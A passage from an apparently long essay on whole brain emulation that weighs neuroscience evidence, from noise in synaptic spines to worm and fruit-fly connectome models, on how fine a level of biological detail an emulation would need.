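The fourth step also depends on what "molecular" means. Jones says that a complete description of the brain's state must include where the relevant molecules are, how many there are and what state each is in. That corresponds roughly to levels 8 and 9. Jones is right that tracking single molecules, at level 10, is out of reach. But the Roadmap estimates that the computers for level 8 would arrive only about a decade after those for level 6, if prices keep falling.

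### Small numbers in synaptic spines

Whether molecules average out depends partly on how many there are. If N molecules switch on and off independently, random fluctuations in the number switched on are typically about 1/√N of the total. For a billion molecules, that is 0.003 per cent. But most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches. *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* puts the number of signalling proteins in a spine at between ten and a few hundred. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* gives about 30 complexes of CaMKII, an enzyme that helps to strengthen synapses. With so few, the fluctuations would be about 18 per cent. *The number of glutamate receptors opened by synaptic stimulation* (2004) reports that, on average, less than one NMDA receptor, a type of channel important for learning, is open at the peak of a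 synapse's response.

Jones is right that the analogy with fluids fails inside spines, because ordinary equations for concentrations poorly describe the small numbers of molecules there. In Bhalla's simulations in *Signaling in small subcellular II*, chemical noise at the volume of a synapse overwhelmed a switch with two stable states.

A modeller may still not need to track every molecule. In *A stochastic signaling network mediates the probabilistic induction of cerebellar long-term depression*, a simulated synapse switches at random between a normal and a weakened state. If the odds of switching depend only on a few quantities, such as the calcium level, a coarser model could switch the synapse at random with those odds and leave out the proteins.

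Real synapses also seem to be much more precise than their noisy parts. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a small block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images. They compared pairs of spines that had received the same signals because they were on the same branch of a neuron and in contact with the same axon (the output fibre of another neuron). Across 17 pairs from three animals, the volumes of the paired spine heads typically varied by only 8.3 per cent, whereas spines in general differed in volume by a factor of 60.

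Bartol and colleagues propose that synapses reach this precision by averaging over time. If a spike releases neurotransmitter with probability p, the number of spikes needed to reduce the variation to CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p · CV²)

With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, n is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. Spine size, which is closely related to a synapse's strength, would then change slowly in response to the average of many fast events, much as the light in a laser responds to the atoms. This favours a cut-off at the level of the synapse. However, the sample is small, and Bartol and colleagues inferred the averaging from the match in sizes rather than observing it. Their result also doesn't give the rule by which a history of signals determines a spine's size.

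### When one neuron changes behaviour

Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment that seems to threaten scale separation. In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to break an infrared beam with their tongues when a weak current stimulated the barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. The researchers then used an electrode beside a single neuron to make it fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded significantly more often when the neuron fired than in trials without stimulation. On average the stimulation produced a response in about 5 per cent of trials, and the effects were stronger but more variable for neurons that were probably inhibitory.

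This result counts against models that keep only the average activity of large groups of neurons, as level 3 does, but not against a level 4 model, which represents every neuron and its spikes. In *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021) simulated 2,600 simple neurons and stimulated one of them. A second circuit, which responded to changes in the network's activity, could detect the stimulation. As in later experiments on rats, detection hardly depended on how long the stimulation lasted but improved when the current was irregular. Bernardi and colleagues chose this detector after one that added up activity failed to match the experiments, so their work shows that a neuron-level model can have the right sensitivity but doesn't show that the rat's brain works the same way.

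A molecular event could still matter if it tipped a neuron into firing and the network amplified the spike. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated from recordings in rats that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They argue that this amplification makes the cortex very noisy, so it probably relies mainly on firing rates rather than the exact timing of each spike. If so, a model could reproduce the computation without reproducing every spike exactly.

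Some of the amplified activity carries information, though. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other neurons they were recording fired more. A computer program could identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others with an accuracy well above chance. An emulation would therefore have to reproduce how a spike spreads as well as the overall level of noise. That still doesn't require simulating molecules, unless the molecular events that trigger spikes carry information of their own, such as part of a memory.

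*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) gives some support to Koene's view that brains work to make themselves predictable. The researchers recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that were moving their whiskers. The number of spikes after each touch varied less than a standard model of random firing predicts, and often varied as little as is mathematically possible. At least in this layer of the cortex, molecular noise has little effect on the response to a touch.

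Koene's answer on scale separation, "Yes-ish", is similarly mixed. He told Muehlhauser that engineers are unlikely to have to map every protein in a brain, but very likely to have to study proteins closely in representative pieces of tissue to learn how to set the parameters of a coarser model. He expects different parts of the brain to need modeling at different levels, but calls this "strictly a hunch".

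## Evidence from neurons, worms and flies

The Roadmap proposes a test that compares models of a small neural system, built at several resolutions, with the original system. This test could also check Koene's hunch about mixed levels. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that a model can pass without predicting every detail, as long as it reproduces the functions that matter for computation.

A model may fail because it is too coarse, or it may have the right level of detail but wrong parameter values or data that nobody has collected yet. One way to find out is to keep the level of detail fixed and fit the unknown parameters to recordings. If the fitted model works, the problem was the data, but if no parameter values work, the model lacks something, though not necessarily finer-scale detail.

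### What a simple model might leave out

The Roadmap rates how likely it is that an emulation would need various complications, and how hard each would be to implement. The ratings are informal. These are the ones that bear most on a model of neurons and synapses:

| Feature | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty of implementing it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synaptic strength | Very likely | Minor |
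| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects | Possible | Medium |

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. In volume transmission, chemicals spread through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a single synapse. Simulations suggest that dopamine released at one synapse is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, including astrocytes. Ephaptic effects occur when electric currents from active neurons make their neighbours more or less excitable.

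None of these features obviously requires tracking individual molecules, which fits a cut-off at level 5 or 6. For volume transmission, a model can store concentrations on a grid. Including glia would increase storage at least tenfold, but their calcium signals change over seconds, so the computer could update them less often. For ephaptic effects, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate a grid of 1.4 trillion boxes, each 10 micrometres wide. The grid would take up about 10 terabytes, compared with 10,000 for a level 5 model, but updating it would take about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell.

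The "minor" ratings cover only the programming, which depends on biological data that must be gathered first. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "a sizeable challenge" to work out quantitatively what each neuromodulator does. They counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected biologists to discover around 50 more transmitters over about 20 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is still unclear how much neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) matter to an emulation.

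### The computing power of a single neuron

The simplest spiking models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, long branches whose channels can amplify some combinations of signals. NMDA receptors, for example, let current through only if neurotransmitter is present and the voltage nearby is already raised. Several synapses active together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same number scattered over the cell, a difference that a point neuron can't represent.

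David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much a point neuron misses in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They took a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron, with many compartments and several kinds of ion channel, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond from its synaptic inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

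So a point neuron is too simple for this type of cell, and an emulation that used one would probably lose some of what the cell computes. But the deep network predicts the spikes even though it contains no ion channels or branches, so a modeller could in principle use it in place of a level 5 neuron. The result is evidence against the most optimistic version of level 4 and for a cut-off not far below it.

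The test can't reveal anything below level 5, because the networks imitated a cell that was a level 5 model. The model's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the test didn't cover learning. The researchers could generate as many training examples as they liked by running the simulation, which nobody can do for each neuron in a living brain.

### Signals outside the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal for the Roadmap's test, since biologists published its connectome in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the connectome predicts how signals spread. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded calcium activity in the others. Their combined recordings from 113 immobilised worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two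 thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

The researchers then simulated the same experiment. They took the strengths of connections from the connectome, inferred from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

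Next they fitted the strengths and signs to the recordings, without allowing any connection that was absent from the connectome. The agreement improved but stayed poor. Incorrect strengths and signs therefore explained only part of the mismatch, at least given the model's other assumptions.

Signalling outside synapses accounted for part of the rest. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, and the connectome predicted their responses somewhat better. They also found 53 pairs in which one neuron reliably affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet activating it set off strong responses in three types of neuron with receptors for its peptides. In the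 mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. Some of the peptide signals took less than a second, so they are not just a slow background influence.

This counts against emulating a worm from its connectome alone, but it doesn't show that the model has to go down to molecules. A peptide signal still runs from one identifiable cell to another, so a modeller can add it as a second set of connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of these connections that combines anatomy, gene activity and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. If the distance a peptide travels matters, the model also needs concentrations, which puts it at level 6. It would need level 7 if the number of receptors changed quickly enough to affect behaviour during a run.

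Randi and colleagues also have positive evidence for a description at the level of cells. For each response they calculated a kernel, a curve k that converts the activity x of the stimulated neuron into the activity y of the responding one:

y(t) = ∫ k(t − s) x(s) ds

The integral adds up the lingering effects of all the first neuron's activity before time t. The kernel combines the effects of synapses, peptides and indirect routes without distinguishing between them. A simulation built from these kernels did not model any molecules, but it was better than the models based on wiring at predicting which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm.

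The kernels for a given pair varied between trials and between animals, presumably partly because the worms' internal states differed. A complete model would have to include whatever those states consist of. Randi and colleagues obtained the kernels by stimulating living worms, so their success supports Koene's complaint that a scan is not enough. The engineered worms were sluggish and may not signal exactly as normal worms do. Peptides may also matter less over short timescales in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

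### Worm models and their missing data

Modellers have tried adding detail instead. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can produce basic crawling, but that only a few of the channels have been recorded, so the project must use values from other species. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues, includes 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. It sends signals to a simulated body and receives feedback from it, and the virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do.

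These are level 5 models, with more detail per neuron than any of the fly models below. But zigzagging towards a chemical is only one behaviour, far short of the substantial range of activity in criterion 3. Schons describes the movements of both virtual worms as limited and often inaccurate. BAAIWorm's builders could check only five of their model neurons against electrical recordings, and they set the properties of the synapses to reproduce activity that others had recorded. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides. With so many gaps, the failure to build a convincing worm is weak evidence about whether level 5 is detailed enough.

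Even the worm's connectome, though mapped long ago, is not fully settled. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity could fail for that reason alone. Criterion 5 would require both to come from the same animal.

Another approach is to predict neural activity without modeling the underlying biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated from scaling that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In the Roadmap's terms, such a model would only be a simulation, because it reproduces the activity but not the mechanism that causes it.

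### A fly brain with one free parameter

The best result for a coarse model comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome of the adult brain, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, into a network of point neurons. Each neuron follows two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

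dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts and g is the input it has recently received. The voltage settles over about T = 20 milliseconds and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires and resets when v reaches −45 millivolts.

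The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The researchers set it using what they knew about how flies respond to sugar, and took everything else from the connectome, earlier measurements, and software that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron uses.

They tested the model on two circuits, one that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed and one that makes it groom its antennae. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, 91 per cent were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because many of the predictions came from a screen in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis. The model scored 95 per cent on the screen, but always predicting no extension would have scored 87 per cent. Excluding the screen, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were correct.

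Other results are harder to explain by luck. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons reliably switched on a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 runs. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons that biologists had linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments on flies confirmed it. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly.

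The model passes the Roadmap's test at a coarse level for parts of two circuits. It is simpler than a full level 4 model because its synapses never change. It also leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and other internal states, and neurons that signal without spikes. Most of these omissions don't seem to matter for predicting which cells take part in a feeding reflex. However, Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, so their results don't show that it can reproduce the detailed activity of a brain.

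The fly model's errors suggest what to add to it. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues think Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model can't show this because its neurons are all silent until stimulated, so there is no activity to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on the flies as silencing Usnea, so Usnea probably relies on a peptide. A model of whole cells can include both background firing and peptides.

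Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a network of about 45,000 neurons with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Lappalainen's team took the wiring from connectomes and trained the remaining 734 parameters to detect movement in film clips. They did not train the network to match recordings from flies, but its neurons developed many of the response properties that biologists had found in real ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. The team reports agreement with 26 earlier studies, but this figure is not a success rate that can be compared with Shiu's. The result depended heavily on having the right connections and signs.

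Because the model was trained on a task, the researchers didn't have to measure the strength of each type of connection. This worked because they knew what the circuit is for, which is much less clear for most of a brain. All neurons of a type also share the same parameters, so the model is of little use for explaining why one fly's vision differs from another's.

Neither model meets criterion 3. They are closer to what the Roadmap calls partial emulations, which cover a single neural system. Shiu's model includes nearly all the neurons in the brain, but it has no activity at rest, and criterion 3 requires states such as sleeping and waking. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with natural background activity.

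### Flies with simulated bodies

Giving a model a body lets researchers test behaviour directly, but it also makes success easier to misread. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes rapid turns like a real fly. An artificial neural network controls it, trained partly by imitating recorded flies. By the Roadmap's definition this is a simulation, because it reproduces the fly's behaviour without modelling its brain. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a connectome produces the behaviour. NeuroMechFly, another virtual body, uses Lappalainen's network for part of its vision when it follows another fly, and other controllers for the rest.

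In March 2026 Eon Systems demonstrated a virtual fly whose movements come from a model of 139,255 spiking neurons wired according to a connectome. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes it walking, turning and grooming its antennae. Nexithon also reports that its behaviour is 91 per cent accurate, but this figure probably comes from Shiu's tests, which involved no simulated body. The model comes nearer to meeting criterion 3 than the others, although three or four actions are a narrow range. It cannot learn, so it does not meet criterion 4.

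A brain connectome also leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. A newer connectome of a male fly includes both, with about 166,000 neurons, and its release led to many online demonstrations in 2026. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those with available source code and found that most lack a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the demonstration that used the video game Beat Saber said that it was overtrained on one music track and did not work on others. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that simple actions such as reflexes survive with engineered actuators, but complex actions need "stand-ins" for coordination.

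A demonstration that relies on a trained controller or a stand-in doesn't test the cut-off, because the added part may make up for what the brain model lacks. Shiu's shuffling experiment would be a useful check, because if a virtual fly walked just as well with its connections scrambled, the connectome would not explain its walking.

### A checklist for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a standard, the "minimal brain emulation", for deciding whether a model counts as an emulation. It grades features such as wiring, cell types and learning, but meeting it does not show how accurate the model is. Schons sets a similar minimum for what the guide calls a biologically faithful emulation. Such an emulation needs a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, neurons with many compartments, non-neuronal cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond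 timing and a virtual body.

A checklist like this partly assumes the answer to the question about scales. If a network of point neurons behaved exactly like a fly, it would pass the Roadmap's test but fail Schons's. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which details are essential, so their standard works better as a list of details that might be essential than as a definition.

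No existing model satisfies Schons's list. Zanichelli and colleagues find that worm models reproduce specific behaviours and that fly models reproduce the workings of known circuits. For the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, most models cover a single circuit, such as the one that keeps the fish in place in a current. Work on mice and humans is at the proof-of-concept stage. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models remain "severely data-constrained", mainly because researchers almost never have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. The zebrafish may be the first good exception. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of that fish within about a year.

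### Whether structure stores memories

None of the worm or fly models tests whether an emulation would keep an individual's memories, as criterion 5 requires. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists. Of these, 70.5 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The respondents did not reach a consensus on which physical features, or which scale, matter most.

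The respondents were less confident that anyone could read the memories out. Their median estimate was about a 40 per cent chance that a static snapshot of a brain's structure would be enough to extract any long-term memories, and they gave a similar figure for building a working emulation from a preserved brain. Much of this doubt could come from people who believe that synapses store memories but doubt that a scan would show how strong each synapse is. It could also come from people who think that the crucial details are molecular. The survey measures opinion, but it shows that specialists have not settled on a cut-off for memory. The respondents' median date for a human emulation was around 2125, about 60 years later than the median in Sandberg's model.

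Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a direct experiment in which researchers train an animal such as a snail or an insect, scan its brain and check whether the emulation shows the trained response. Suppose a fly had learned to avoid a smell, and its emulation, built without any recordings from that fly, avoided the smell too. The scan must then have captured the memory, and the model must have been detailed enough to use it. If the emulation showed no sign of the memory, researchers would still have to work out whether the problem was in the scan or the model.
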